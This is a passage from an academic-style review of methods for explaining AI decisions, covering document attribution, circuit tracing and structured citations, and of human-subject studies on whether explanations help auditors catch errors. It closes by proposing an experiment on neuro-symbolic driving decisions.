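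Other methods need fewer runs but lose some accuracy. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes substituting a smaller model and finds that the scores then match the original model less well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid fitting a new weighted sum for every answer. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, can be computed exactly when there are only a few documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that an approximation requiring less computation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when software has selected them all for the same question.

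### Tracing circuits inside the model

Removal tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal values can also examine how information passes from the prompt to the answer. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run into another and check whether the output changes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used this technique in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to find the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce citations. These parts relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the document refer to the same entity. This fits Khan and Bhuyan's finding that four copied words can move a citation.

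Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 describe attribution graphs, which trace "the chain of intermediate steps" from a specific prompt to a response (quoted in Willison, 2025, *27th March 2025*). The steps are features, internal patterns that researchers can often match to a recognizable idea. A graph is a hypothesis that needs testing. According to the review *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers suppressed, activated or swapped features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

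A graph might show a path from the word "MAJOR" in the earlier record to the severity label. If suppressing the features on that path changed the label to MINOR, the auditor would have good evidence that the path affected the label. A graph could in principle also show whether the finding about clean material came from the laboratory report or the inspection report, which removal cannot establish.

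Circuit tracing is much harder to carry out than a removal test. The auditor needs the model's weights, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually does not have, and specialists have to group and interpret the features. Each result covers only one prompt. It can prove that the tested features affected the answer, but not that the graph includes everything that did. For now, circuit tracing is more practical for investigating a serious failure than for routine audits.

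### Typed answers with named sources

Rombach and colleagues restrict the model's answer to three labels. A company could also require the model to name a source and quote it exactly, which software can check, as in the layered record. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) evaluates such citations by whether they identify the right document and passage and whether the passage supports the claim. A citation could meet all these criteria even if the document had no effect on the model's answer.

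Removal tests are easier to interpret with a fixed set of labels, because a change from MAJOR to MINOR is unambiguous, whereas free text may change its wording for no important reason. ProvenAI measures influence mainly by how many words change, and sets its threshold so that about half the documents count as influential. Its finding that seven uncited documents influenced one answer is therefore weaker than it sounds.

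Structured evidence can also identify material that affects the answer. *DocTrace* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long documents and records its evidence in a graph. Covering the cited evidence changed 82.8% of the originally correct answers, while covering the same amount of uncited material changed 9.6%. This is good evidence that the citations were usually relevant to the answer. However, the test did not compare the graph with ordinary citations from the same model, so it does not show that the graph structure made the citations relevant.

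To narrow the problem, the company has to restrict what the model receives, because restricting the output mostly makes the record neater. It could give the model only the laboratory report and ask whether there were particles in the material, allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "not stated". It could do the same with the inspection report, and a rule could then return CRITICAL if either answer was "yes". The earlier case could not affect those answers, because it would not be in the prompt. A separate step could use the earlier case to choose between MINOR and MAJOR, and the log would record that the case was available only in that step.

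The auditor would still have to check how the model interpreted each report. Because the design gives the model only one report at a time, the model cannot detect that the laboratory tested a different batch from the one the inspector opened.

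## Whether explanations help people judge decisions

An audit ends with a person deciding whether to accept the system's decision. All five views depend on the assumption that this person will judge better after reading a derivation, a guarantee, a comparison of plans, a log of checks or a layered record. Few researchers have tested that assumption.

### What a good test would measure

Suppose a reviewer at the drug company checks 100 severity labels, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. In this invented example, explanations change the reviewer's judgments as follows:

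| What the reviewer sees | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Label and explanation | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78 |

The overall score improves, but the reviewer now misses 18 errors instead of 10. A test therefore has to report results separately for right and wrong decisions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance in the usual way, as accepting a system's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to a system that should not make it. The study measured how often people used the system's predictions separately from how much they said they trusted it.

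A good test would also ask people to predict what the system will do in a new case, which researchers call simulatability. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes this from judging whether a given answer is correct. Someone who knows that the car stops whenever its log contains "pedestrian" can predict perfectly when it will stop and still not notice that it has mistaken a poster for a pedestrian. Time also matters, because a passenger has seconds to judge a decision and an investigator may have weeks. Higher confidence alone is not a benefit, since it can rise as much for wrong judgments as for right ones.

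### Shortening a derivation

Saribatur and colleagues tested whether removing detail from a derivation helps people learn from it. Their participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations from xclingo, the tool that builds justification trees, and then classified six new specimens without explanations.

In a simplified version of one task, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower that lives in water or mud needs water. The researchers shortened such explanations in two ways. Clustering replaces "water" with "water or mud", because a flower that lives in either needs water. Removal drops the condition about spiky leaves if every flower in the set has them.

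| Explanation | People | Accuracy, compared with the full version | Answer time, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | | |
| Clustering | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

The paper reports a sample of 99, but the groups add up to 97. It gives no effect sizes, but its test statistics imply that clustering raised accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations and the combination by about 0.7. The type of explanation accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in accuracy. These effects are sizeable but very uncertain. The accuracy p-values in the table appear to be uncorrected, and a strict correction for six comparisons would raise them to about 0.05 and 0.10.

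Saribatur and colleagues attribute the gain in speed to removal, because the group with both changes was also faster than the group with clustering alone. This inference is reasonable, but removal alone did not produce a significant gain. Neither confidence nor ratings of usefulness differed significantly between the groups, so a survey of opinions would not have shown the improvement in accuracy.

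The task had no neural component. Participants read each specimen's attributes in a table, and the attributes were always correct. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people learn rules from derivations, which is relevant to the symbolic half of a hybrid system. It did not test whether people would notice if a neural network got a cactus's attributes wrong.

Removing conditions judged irrelevant is also riskier in a hybrid system. The researchers decided what was irrelevant from a fixed set of specimens that included the test cases, so nothing they dropped could matter in the test. A deployed system will encounter cases outside any such set. If the camera lens was clean in every case the developers considered, "lens clean" would disappear from the explanations, and an auditor would get no reminder of that condition when mud covered the lens.

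### When rules make learners worse

Explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people strategies that a program had learned for noughts and crosses. They disguised the game as one about islands and resources so participants could not rely on experience. Before and after training, participants chose moves in positions they could win in one, two or three moves. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only half received explanations based on the program's rules.

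The main comparison covered 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. The group with explanations did better on two-move wins after training (p = 0.028), but its performance on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Explanations made no significant difference to performance on one-move wins.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than working out the answer directly. The two-move rule is to make a move that gives you two lines needing one more mark and leaves your opponent with none. It meets both conditions. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which is probably too many to learn, since participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggested a limit of two to four. The one-move rule is no easier to apply than working out the answer directly.

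The explanation is plausible, but the researchers estimated the limit from the same experiments it is meant to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), reports that learners benefited when lessons introduced concepts in order of increasing complexity. Learning a strategy differs from checking a decision, but these results are a reason not to assume that a complete derivation helps an auditor more than a partial one.

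### Following explanations of plans

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation, which corrects a user's picture of the task, on 27 people. Each participant saw 12 maps of a building after a disaster, which could be out of date, along with a robot's proposed route. Participants could ask the robot for corrections before judging whether the route was the best available or merely workable. Those who asked were right in the large majority of cases, even when the corrections proved only that the route was workable. Most participants also said their trust in the robot had grown.

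Participants were told that approving an impossible route would carry a heavy penalty, but none of the routes was impossible, and every correction was true. The study is good evidence that people can use accurate corrections, but it cannot show whether they would reject one based on a misread door. It also had no group without access to explanations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, published in 2026, still relies on early map studies when it calls the approach natural and effective.

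The evidence on contrastive explanations is similarly limited. In the study for *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning assistant, 32 of 35 participants asked for an explanation, which shows that people wanted explanations but not that the explanations helped them. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) found that people understood a robot's action better when it came with a justification, and that selective explanations took them less time. However, an explanation that combined all three factors under study did not improve understanding as the researchers had expected.

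People may also prefer an explanation that does not help them perform better. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon and score as close as possible to the maximum of 27 points. Those who discussed the plan with a language model averaged 20.8 points, and those who received answers from fixed templates averaged 20.5. The difference was not significant, yet the language-model group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found this type better than none.

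### Checking a system that is sometimes wrong

Two recent studies, both using concept bottleneck models, come closer to an audit. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 705 people. In one, 363 people each judged ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The model was wrong about two of the ten.

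Participants without help were right 76% of the time. Those who saw the model's label reached 81%, and those who also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", reached 83%. A fourth group that could change the concepts and watch the label update also reached 83%. The differences among the three groups with help were not significant.

The emails that the model got wrong are more informative. On these, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). The overall scores imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time on the other emails. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them more likely to reject right ones, which is what an auditor needs. The evidence is limited because each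 person saw only two faulty decisions.

In the other experiment, 342 people sorted photographs of two sparrow species. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that concept models improve people's accuracy only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively interact with the model. They also found signs that concept errors reduced trust.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, obtained less encouraging results. They had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Half of the players used a model that gave the best move about 99% of the time in tests. The other half used a model trained on cards whose aces and sevens were styled differently from those in the game, so it misread some cards and gave the best move only 81% of the time.

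A derivation can hide this kind of misreading, but the players could see the real cards. Of the 52 players who could correct the model's reading, only 23 ever did. In a companion study, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosed skin lesions with a model that was correct on 70% of the images, and seven of the 12 participants made corrections.

Furby and colleagues found that concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve accuracy. Being able to make corrections often increased people's trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. The results may differ from the email study's partly because of the number of concepts. Bogani and colleagues displayed six at once, while the skin model had 22 in a scrolling list.

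Both studies used models that learned how to get from concepts to a decision, rather than deriving it from written rules. The results are therefore evidence about whether people check symbols, but not about how they react to a chain of valid logical steps.

### Whether a tidy derivation earns too much trust

If the car's log leads by valid steps from "no pedestrian" to "drive on", a reader may assume that the network's output is as reliable as the logic. Related experiments suggest that this is a serious risk. Stan describes a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) with 3,800 participants, in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. They seem to have been overloaded with information and to have anchored on the model's figures. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites several more studies in which explanations made people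 agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right.

*STL* (2023) tested whether people could tell from a specification in temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time, whether a system would behave safely. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts in formal methods overestimated how interpretable they were. A company that asks an expert to approve a shield's safety requirement should therefore test the expert's understanding on example cases instead of relying on the expert's approval.

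In the email study, by contrast, visible concepts helped people catch errors. The results may be compatible, because a reader can check "time pressure" against a short email in seconds, whereas a long derivation takes attention away from the input. But this is a guess, because none of these experiments compared people who saw a valid derivation from a false symbol with people who saw the same wrong decision without the derivation. For neuro-symbolic systems, it is therefore unknown whether derivations help or hinder people in catching errors, or by how much.

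In a July 2026 review, Stan found a shortage of human-subject studies across the field, which helps to explain the gap. Stan recommends user studies, or tests designed around auditors, for high-stakes systems.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could run the missing comparison with a driving system like the one in the running example. They would need three types of decision: correct ones, wrong ones caused by a false symbol, and wrong ones caused by a missing or faulty rule, as when the car has no rule about fallen trees. Most of the decisions should be correct, because people who expect frequent errors look harder for them. Each participant would judge the decisions with one of four displays:

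| Display | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Camera frame and decision | Baseline |
| The same, with the derivation | Tests whether a derivation helps or misleads |
| The same, with the derivation and a warning that the symbols are unverified | Tests whether trust labels prevent over-reliance |
| The same, with a fluent text of equal length that contains no reasons | Tests whether any text has the same effect |

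All participants would see the camera frame, so they could in principle catch a false symbol. They would accept or reject each decision, identify the faulty part if they rejected it, and predict what the car would do after one change to the scene. The researchers would record the time taken and use confidence ratings only to check whether people were more confident in their correct judgments than in their incorrect ones.

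The most important result would be how often the first two groups accepted decisions based on a false symbol. If the group with derivations accepted more of these decisions, the derivations would be leading people to trust symbols they shouldn't. The researchers should analyse faulty rules separately, because a derivation could easily help people notice a bad rule while distracting them from a bad symbol.

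The experiment would not have to be very large. Each group would need about 216 independent judgments of decisions with false symbols to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the email study (55% against 68%). If each person judged eight of these decisions and their answers were modestly correlated with one another (0.2), that would take about 65 people per group, or 260 in all. Each of Bogani and colleagues' experiments had more participants than that, though they recruited from the general public. Finding 260 professional auditors of such systems would be much harder, so researchers would probably have to start with the public and repeat the main comparison with a smaller group of auditors.
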